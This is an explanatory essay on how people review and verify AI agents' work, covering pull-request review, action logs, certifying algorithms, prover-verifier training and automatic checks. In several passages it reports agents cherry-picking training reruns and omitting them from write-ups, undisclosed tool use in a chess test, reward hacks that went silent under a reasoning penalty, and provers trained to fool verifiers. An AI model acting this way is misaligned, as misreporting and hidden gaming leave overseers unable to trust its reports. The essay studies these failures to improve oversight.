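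Splitting the work has drawbacks. Each part has to run without the later ones, which may require extra code, and six requests can mean six waits for a reviewer. The split also makes some errors harder to see. If part 3 calculates refunds in cents and part 4 expects dollars, both can pass their own tests and the shop will pay out a hundred times too much. The trial refund in part 6 is meant to catch this kind of mistake, so somebody has to check the amount as well as whether the payment arrived.

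It's better to ask for the sequence before the agent starts. If all 900 lines already exist, the agent can still split them, and the shop can then compare the original version with the result of the six parts to check that they are identical.

Reviewers say they want changes of this kind. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written by AI. Respondents said their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the standard automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A correct change can lack all of these, which leaves the reviewer to work out what it is for and whether it is safe. But these are people's accounts of what they would do, and they may behave differently when many requests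 are waiting.

### When agents write most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the number of pull requests grows faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

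Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

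The share of requests with a silent approval (one without a comment) barely changed. But because the load had doubled, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals, while still commenting on only about three requests a month. A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval does not prove that nobody read the code. However, the median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

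Even so, the company's usual signs of trouble did not increase. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written request than after merging another request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

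One reading is that quality did not fall. The models improved during the study, and the AI reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch. Developers may also have checked more before they opened a request. Serious visible failures would have forced somebody to revert the changes, and the data continued for ten months after the announcement, which gave such failures time to appear.

Alternatively, errors may have entered the program but not yet surfaced. A revert or a fix happens only after somebody notices a mistake, and people were commenting on a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues looked for fixes within 7 and 14 days, but the undefined variable in Firecrawl lasted 42 days and the failed backup in Wu's system lasted 60. Much of the code was also new, because AI-written requests rose most steeply after November 2025. Bug-fix requests per developer rose to 2.6 times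 their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old mistakes or new ones, and the increase may partly reflect the more regular titles that AI tools write.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible. That seems right to me, because the data are good evidence about visible failures but weak evidence about silent errors. Even at the same error rate, three times as many requests would add roughly three times as many errors to the program, and somebody would have to find them. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so others may not get such favourable results.

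### Why studies of agents' changes disagree

Studies of public repositories disagree even on simple questions, such as how many agent-written pull requests get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% had no recorded human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among merged requests, the unreviewed share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is roughly the same as the share for requests written by people. Figures from 2025 may therefore be out of date.

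The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work. Whether they find mistakes depends on whether they read the diff, which the records do not show. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written requests merged in under a minute. Nobody reviewed those properly after they opened, although some developers may have read the changes in the agent's window first.

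Studies also differ on the number of review rounds. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations. A study by He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found no difference in the number of rounds. However, the AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

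The most important disagreement is about defects, between two studies of the same dataset. AIDev is a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched it for later requests that corrected a mistake in an earlier one within 30 days. A language model classified each pair, and its results agreed well with a human checker's. By this measure, 3.68% of merged agent requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of human requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) instead reports that agents' requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and that most of the differences were not statistically significant.

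The two teams selected different parts of the data and measured different outcomes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues included all programming languages, required at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of a project's popularity) and ended their comparison in June 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took 2,275 merged requests by agents and 2,275 by people from Python projects with over 100 stars, and extended the data to November 2025. They measured whether a request was associated with commits that introduced a bug, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured whether a later request corrected it within 30 days.

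The results may conflict less than they seem to. The 1.62 ratio comes from only 74 agent requests and 95 human ones with a confirmed fix, so the true ratio could be close to 1. In the test by He and colleagues, the comparison of bug fixes with new features has a margin of error of about two percentage points, judging by its p-value, so it could also have missed a gap as small as the 1.3 points in AIDev.

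A fix also shows that somebody found the mistake, so if agents' requests get more fixes, they may contain more errors, or people may be finding the errors sooner. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, for agents and people alike. When an agent's work was fixed, the same agent wrote the fix 69.6% of the time, but we don't know whether the agent or a person noticed the problem. Most of these requests date from 2025, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current agents.

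### Descriptions that do not match the code

Reviewers usually read a pull request's description before its diff, and the description shapes what they expect to see. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests on how well the description matched the diff. They based the score on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. That figure is a rough estimate because, in a hand-labelled sample, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches and about a quarter of the requests it flagged were false alarms.

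Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 requests with partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it was generic or unfinished. A false claim makes omitted work even harder to spot, because a reviewer who reads that the agent added a test for refunds has less reason to check for one. The simplest defence is to match each claim to lines in the diff, then look for lines that no claim covers.

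Developers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged requests that merged took an average of 55.8 hours to do so, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The differences remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But only 115 flagged requests merged, compared with 18,282 others, and the pattern varied between agents. Flagged requests from OpenAI's Codex took 38.6 hours to merge, compared with 5.7 hours for its other requests. Flagged requests from GitHub Copilot merged faster than its other requests, but there were only eight of them.

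The low acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers noticed the mismatches. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues list phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it" among the warning signs. They also describe the extra 40 hours as wasted, but this is elapsed time, and a request may have spent most of it waiting.

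Descriptions are also a poor guide to how much attention a request will need. Dao and colleagues tried to predict which requests would attract the most reviews and comments. In repositories not used for training, a model based on the description text had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while one based mainly on the size and spread of the change reached 0.83. A team with too many requests could use the second model to decide which ones to schedule time for. But it predicts review effort, not errors, so it would rate a one-word change from "break" to "continue" as easy to review even if it introduced a bug.

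### Spreadsheets, documents and data

Reviewing diffs works well for code because a program is text, each line has a definite meaning, and a computer can test the result. Other kinds of work have some of these advantages but rarely all three.

A word processor's tracked changes work well when an agent makes light edits to a document. If the agent rewrites all of it, nearly every sentence is new and the reader gains little from seeing the old ones. Tracked changes also can't show whether a new sentence is true. The invented references in Deloitte's report to the Australian government would have looked like any other added text, and a reader had to look them up to learn that they did not exist.

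Even experts who read a document critically can miss most of its mistakes. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers with nine major errors planted in the research methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper. They had the full text, so they didn't miss the others because a diff hid them. A narrower question, such as whether the statistics suited the design, would probably have helped them, just as a single-purpose change narrows what a programmer has to check.

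Spreadsheets are harder to review because they show results and hide the formulas that produce them. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth. One formula in their spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. The average looked ordinary. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, found the mistake in 2013 after the economists sent him the file.

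People who inspect the formulas do better, but still miss many errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet, with measures to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% on average. They then met in groups of three, and the groups caught 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught alone. The students were also overconfident when they worked alone, much like the programmers who missed silent defects.

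A useful diff for a spreadsheet compares formulas and typed-in numbers instead of results. If an agent corrects one exchange rate, 3,000 displayed values may change even though only one entry did. If an agent replaces a formula with the number it currently produces, no displayed value changes, so a comparison of results would miss the mistake until somebody updates the inputs. Reviewers can also ask the agent to save a separate version for each kind of change, such as new data, new formulas and new formatting, so that a one-cell edit doesn't get lost among thousands of cosmetic ones.

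In a large table, the rows a job missed can matter more than the rows it changed. A diff of the concert app's table after the geocoding job would have listed the rows that gained coordinates, and a reviewer could have checked any of them against a map. The diff would have left out the 204 shows without coordinates, because their rows had not changed, so the reviewer would also have needed the full list of shows.

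## Summaries, action logs and evidence attached to the result

Some delegated work can't be checked with a diff because it leaves nothing to compare. For example, if a parent asks an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the result is a single dollar figure. But the agent can attach other material to the figure, such as a log of its steps, a summary, citations, and a list of the requirements it met and the assumptions it made.

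In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser, a question about a family planning four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. These choices would appear differently in a summary, an action log and evidence attached to the result.

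| Material | Errors it can expose | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Log of steps | A wrong page, a failed command | One bad step among hundreds of routine ones |
| Summary | An unsuitable overall approach | A bad step within a sensible approach |
| Citations | A figure that its source doesn't support | A better source that the agent never opened |
| Requirements met | A condition that the result fails | A condition that nobody listed, or a false tick |
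| Assumptions | A choice the user would have made differently | A choice the agent made without noticing |

In the aquarium example, the agent might truthfully write in its summary that it looked up prices and calculated the savings, without mentioning that one price was an estimate. The log would include the estimate, but only among the other entries. A list of assumptions could show it to the parent in one line.

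A log written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes. One participant used the agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent logged three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart had only two. A screenshot would have shown the real contents. The agent's written reasoning has the same weakness, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests.

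### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could consult Magentic-UI's full log, which included screenshots and summaries. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, participants and their agents got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of 12. Only three of the six people whose agent had estimated the youth price noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

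Participants found the log wordy and repetitive. Many focused on the final result, or opened the log only if something in the result looked unlikely. One person noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Only two noticed the assumption about residency, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

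The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements, each ticked or unticked. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
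|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this mistake because it showed the process but not how well the agent had carried out each step. Others were reassured by the mere presence of evidence, including one person who accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

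The specification may have done best partly because it made people work harder. Participants went back to the original log eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some complained that the specification was hard to relate to what the agent had done. The result is also uncertain because each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier tasks. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

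For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the evidence was missing, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original log. Half of the answers were wrong.

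| Measure | Original log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all judgments | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answers caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence out of 7, wrong answers missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual results:

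g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate differences. People who caught a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is roughly two-thirds of that, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times are normally distributed, a *g* of −0.65 means that a random catch with the new interface would be faster than a random catch with the old log about 68% of the time.

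The interval for this result includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance. The result also excludes every wrong answer that people missed. Across all judgments, the new interface saved 12 seconds.

The interval for accuracy is even less informative, since it runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement. But the underlying counts can be worked out from the reported percentages and averages, and they are discouraging. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface scored two points higher only because people using the original log had rejected two correct answers.

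More worryingly, people using the new interface were more confident when they missed an error. With the original log, their average confidence was 5.05 when they rightly accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted an incorrect one, so low confidence was a useful sign of a mistake. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, and that sign disappeared. There were only 11 missed errors per interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. The result is still plausible, because a row of green ticks looks like the outcome of an independent check.

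The researchers made the annotations by hand and relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly logged as met still got a tick. Automating the annotations could add further mistakes. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

A checklist would be safer if each requirement stayed unticked until someone or something other than the agent had checked it. The user could write the requirements before the run, so that the agent's answer can't influence them. Participants especially valued the assumptions, and one preferred the specification because only it showed what the agent had failed to find. They also wanted to know which sources the agent had never consulted. They can't learn this from an action log, because it records only what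 the agent did.

### Results that carry their own proof

A reader who sees only a tick beside a result has to trust whoever put it there. For some problems, a program can avoid this by returning a witness, which is extra information that proves the answer correct and is easy to check. Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), the program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*. A separate program, the checker, receives all three and accepts them only if *w* proves that *y* is the correct output for *x*.

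The *Framework* illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The program returns the divisor *g* of *a* and *b* together with two whole numbers, *s* and *t*, such that

g = s × a + t × b

Suppose the inputs are 546 and 714, and the program returns 42 with the witness *s* = 4 and *t* = −3. The checker confirms that 42 divides both numbers (546 = 13 × 42 and 714 = 17 × 42) and that 4 × 546 − 3 × 714 = 42. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide 4 × 546 − 3 × 714, so no common divisor can be larger than 42.

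If a bug made the program return 14, a careless check might pass it, since 14 divides both 546 and 714. But every sum of multiples of those numbers is a multiple of 42, so no choice of *s* and *t* gives 14. The checker would reject the answer in the same run, the first time the bug affected a result, even if nobody had written a test for that case.

The developers of LEDA, a library of standard algorithms, adopted this approach around 1995 and rewrote all of their algorithms to produce witnesses. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), a wrong answer could then go unnoticed only if the checker missed the invalid witness. The developers kept the checkers so simple that readers could see they were correct. The *Framework* goes further and proves the checkers correct with theorem-proving software.

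*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes two properties a witness needs. It must be easy to see why a valid witness proves the answer, and easy to check that a particular witness is valid. "Easy" is a loose standard, as *GraphTrials* (2024) points out, although a limit on the checker's running time can make part of it precise. *GraphTrials* applies the idea to drawings that let a person see the proof. For example, a drawing of a network with no crossing lines proves that the network can be drawn that way.

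### Witnesses for ordinary work

An agent can return evidence that makes each claim quick to check, even though most office work has no mathematical proof. If the agent reports that sales rose 12%, it can link the figure to the two spreadsheet cells it came from and show the formula, so the reader only has to open the cells and repeat one division. For a statement about a contract, the agent can quote the exact sentence and give its page number.

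Linking each figure in a report to its source can change which checks are worth doing. Suppose a report has 40 figures and a reader needs five minutes to trace each one. Checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, so the reader probably won't do it. If links reduce each check to 20 seconds, checking all 40 takes about 13 minutes.

Requiring a source for every figure also exposes some errors before anyone opens a link. In a table of aquarium prices, the estimated youth price would have no source beside it. An agent might invent a source to fill the gap, but the link would then fail or lead to a page without the price. Trying to open the fictitious references in Deloitte's report would have exposed them.

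A claim that something is complete needs evidence that accounts for every item. An agent can prove that a cheap train ticket exists by showing it, but to prove that the ticket is the cheapest, it must account for all the others. In a job that processes a list, the simplest evidence is a set of counts that must add up. For the geocoding job, the number of shows with coordinates plus the number without must equal the number scheduled. A program can produce these totals directly from the table, so they don't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

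Summaries, logs and links prove less than a mathematical witness does. A link to a cell shows where a number came from, but the cell may contain an old price or the wrong quarter. Participants in the third interface study tended to check the parts that had clear answers, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. If a user wanted sales figures for fiscal quarters and the agent used calendar quarters, the result is wrong even if all 40 of its links are accurate. The reader therefore has to check the assumptions separately.

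### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early attempt, which used school maths problems. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

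During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had served as the checker in training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. A model can therefore learn to write wrong answers that are harder to recognise, and developers risk teaching it to do so if they reward answers for convincing people without knowing which answers are right.

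Training the helpful prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver is first trained purely for accuracy, then a translator is trained to make the solver's solution easier to check without changing the answer. If the translator is faithful, it should make flaws in the solver's reasoning easier to see rather than hide them behind a better argument.

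Both methods need problems with known answers, because training the verifier requires labels showing which solutions are correct. The methods suit mathematics and some programming, but they are much harder to apply to a market report, where checkers may disagree about whether the work is right.

### Write-ups that overstate the result

A report can mislead even if it is easy to read and contains no false statements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. They had to invent a training method for language models that matched one in a recent paper they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

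Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the two agents, Fable and Sol, struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

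A few repeated runs can make an ineffective method look successful. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will average about 53. A reader who sees only the 53 can't tell it from a real improvement, so the agent should report the number of attempts and the discarded scores next to the result.

Newer models had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its training data probably included the paper. The model based its method on a partial reconstruction of the published one, and it had searched the code for the method's name. Its account did not mention the earlier work.

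In these cases, the log held the information that the write-up left out. Owen and Bye note that a person would have to check all of the agents' research, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. A narrower check might recover some of that benefit. For example, a second program could count the training runs in the log and compare the total with the number in the write-up.

An agent may leave something out of its report without having cheated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which Astra was instructed to play chess as a measure of "your ability". It used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang suspected that the model might count available tools as part of its ability. After Hoang added a definition that required it to rely on its own reasoning, Astra used Stockfish in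 none of five games. The clearer instructions seem to have prevented the behaviour, though five games is a small sample. Whether or not the original instructions allowed Stockfish, anyone who read only the final output would have misjudged how well the model plays. A required list of the tools used would have corrected that impression.

### When a penalty hides shortcuts

Training can make an agent's account less complete. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

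During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the terms would have concluded that the penalty was working.

If those features track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, while the number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the change therefore came from the increase in silent hacks, and little from the decrease in mentioned ones.

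In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The finding also concerns the reasoning a model writes as it works, and training may affect a final report to a user differently. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

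### Rewarding admissions of error

The same problem can arise wherever a penalty depends on an admission. Suppose a concealed error costs an agent *P* points in training if a grader finds it, the grader finds a share *q* of concealed errors, and an admitted error costs *A* points. Training will favour admission only if

A < q × P

If the penalty is 10 points and graders find 39% of concealed errors, an agent that conceals an error loses an average of 3.9 points. Admitting the error is better than concealing it if the agent loses 3 points for the admission, but much worse if it loses the full 10. If graders find only 20% of concealed errors, concealment loses an average of 2 points, so even the 3-point admission is worse. Lenient treatment of admissions therefore works only if checks also find a reasonable share of the errors agents don't admit.

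*A* should stay above zero so that an agent scores lower for an admitted error than for correct work. Graders should also give credit only for specific admissions. A user who reads "I could not find the youth price and used an estimate of $20" knows what to check and how to correct it. A warning that the answer may contain mistakes applies to any answer, so a model that got credit for such warnings would learn to add one every time.

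People who delegate work rarely control how a model is trained, but they can make omissions harder by asking for a short list of whatever the agent estimated, skipped or failed to find, and by treating each entry as useful information instead of a reason to reject the work. An empty list is only weak evidence that nothing was left out, because many of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested left files unread without saying so. The software around the agent can fill in part of the list from its own records, such as which files the agent never opened and how many times it repeated an experiment.

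## Tests, self-checks and second reviewers

A list of what an agent skipped helps only if someone reads it, but an automatic check can flag a mistake without a reader. It tests whether the work meets a set condition, and stops the run or raises an alert if it doesn't. This exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only if they violate a condition that somebody thought to write down. Many teams now ask a second AI model to look for the errors these checks don't cover.

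### Stopping at the first broken assumption

Each step of a task relies on assumptions about earlier steps, such as that a file exists or an amount is in dollars. A program that "fails fast" tests these assumptions as it goes and stops as soon as one is false. The error then surfaces almost at once, and no later work builds on it.

Suppose an agent writes a script to convert 400 invoices from euros to dollars. For each invoice, the script asks an online service for that day's exchange rate. To keep the script running through brief faults, the agent adds a fallback:

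```
try:
    rate = get_rate("EUR", invoice.date)
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

The last two lines mean that if anything goes wrong, the script uses a rate of 1.0. The true rate is about 1.15. After invoice 130, the account reaches its daily quota and the service starts returning quota errors. The script discards them and converts the other 270 invoices at 1.0. An invoice for €1,000 comes out as $1,000 instead of $1,150, which looks normal, and the script finishes by printing "400 invoices converted". If the invoices average €1,000, the office has undercharged its customers by $40,500.

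The repair is to delete the fallback and add a check:

```
rate = get_rate("EUR", invoice.date)
if not 0.8 < rate < 1.6:
    raise ValueError(f"Implausible EUR rate: {rate}")
```

A failed lookup now halts the script at invoice 131 and prints the service's message, "quota exceeded", so whoever sees it knows the cause. The range check is for cases where the service returns a wrong number, such as the rate for yen. It would not have caught the original error, because 1.0 is a plausible exchange rate, and only removing the fallback exposes that error. Catch-all error handling like the fallback was common in the AI-written commits that Liu and colleagues examined.

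A hard stop leaves 270 invoices waiting until somebody deals with the quota. If a single invoice has an unreadable date, it makes more sense to set that one aside, convert the rest and report both numbers. Stopping everything is right when the broken assumption affects all the later work, or when the number of set-aside items exceeds a limit. Users can also put stop conditions in ordinary instructions, for instance by telling an agent to stop rather than estimate if it can't find the youth price.

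### Tests written before the work

An agent that writes its tests after the program can build the same mistake into both. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A test built on the same mistake would check that such classes merge, and it would pass.

Writing the tests first gives the user a quick chance to spot the misunderstanding, though it won't correct it. "A class from 9 to 10 and a class from 10 to 11 stay separate" takes a few seconds to read, and most people will find it easier to judge than a "less than or equal to" in the middle of a function. The new tests should run once before the agent starts and should fail, because the feature doesn't exist yet. A test that already passes can't show that the agent added anything. From then on, either the agent should be unable to edit the tests or the reviewer should see every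 edit.

Passing tests is weaker evidence than it seems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming tasks whose tests people had screened for fairness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 agent-written changes that had passed those tests, and a stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them.

### Looking at the world after an action

When an agent reports that it has sent an email or made a payment, its only evidence may be that some service accepted the request. A better check is to look up the result in the place where it matters, preferably by a different route from the one the agent used. For a payment, that means finding it in the payment company's records and comparing the amount and recipient with the instruction. For a backup, it means restoring a file and opening it.

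An email can bounce ten minutes after the mail server accepts it, so some actions need a second check later. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. The agent should look it up before trying again, or it may pay twice.

A check inside a job cannot run if the job never starts, which is how one of the analyses in Wu's system stayed missing. The usual remedy is a separate program that raises an alert if it hasn't received a message from the job by a set time, such as 7 a.m.

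### Defects that nobody mentioned

Tests written in advance can't cover a problem that nobody has thought of. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents avoid such problems on their own. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the second request fixed a defect that the first had introduced. The median gap between the two was 88 days, and the longest was over three years. Those figures are for the original developers' defects, and nobody has measured how long the agents' versions of the same defects would have lasted.

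Patel and colleagues gave each agent the first task with no hint of the later fix, then ran the tests from both requests on its code. On average, the 11 models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they avoided the later defect in only about a quarter of those, or 14.8% of all tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task and avoided the defect in 24.5% of all tasks.

One task was to change the order of steps when a Python library builds a class. Users often supplied a generator, which can be read only once. In the new order, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. All 11 models missed this problem, which was eventually fixed with one line.

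Agents rarely had trouble with the repair itself. Five of the models fixed the defect 91.2% of the time when given a description of it. Without the description, they both completed the original task and avoided the defect only 19.9% of the time. Some of that gap comes from failures to finish the task, but most of it must come from failing to notice the defect. Agents did worse on defects that would silently give a wrong result (12.5%) than on those that would raise an error (18.5%).

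None of this shows that agents have less foresight than people, because Patel and colleagues chose tasks in which the original developer had missed the defect. Those developers would score zero on the benchmark. The benchmark also can't show how common such defects are in ordinary work.

Patel and colleagues then tried two ways of improving foresight in three models. One was a longer prompt telling the agent to look for cases the task didn't mention. The other was the review command built into the agent's software, which had the agent inspect and repair its finished work. The table gives the share of tasks completed without the later defect, with the share completed at all in brackets.

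| Model | No help | Foresight prompt | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% (84.4%) | 31.6% (82.6%) | 24.1% (69.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% (77.8%) | 32.6% (75.5%) | 35.9% (68.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% (59.9%) | 13.7% (44.8%) | 18.4% (57.1%) |

The prompt helped two models and hurt the third. Patel and colleagues write in their introduction that popular review skills did not improve foresight, but in their results it rose for all three models, though Sonnet's gain was three tasks. The main problem with self-review was that it damaged finished work. After reviewing its own code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 15% of the tasks it would have been expected to complete without the review. The agents could not see the tests that scored them. A user who has tests from before the work can rerun them after the self-review and discard any repair that breaks them, which should keep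 some of the gain with less damage.

### What developers do with AI reviews

The easiest way to judge an AI reviewer is to count how many of its comments developers act on. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 AI comments from pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers or maintainers had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

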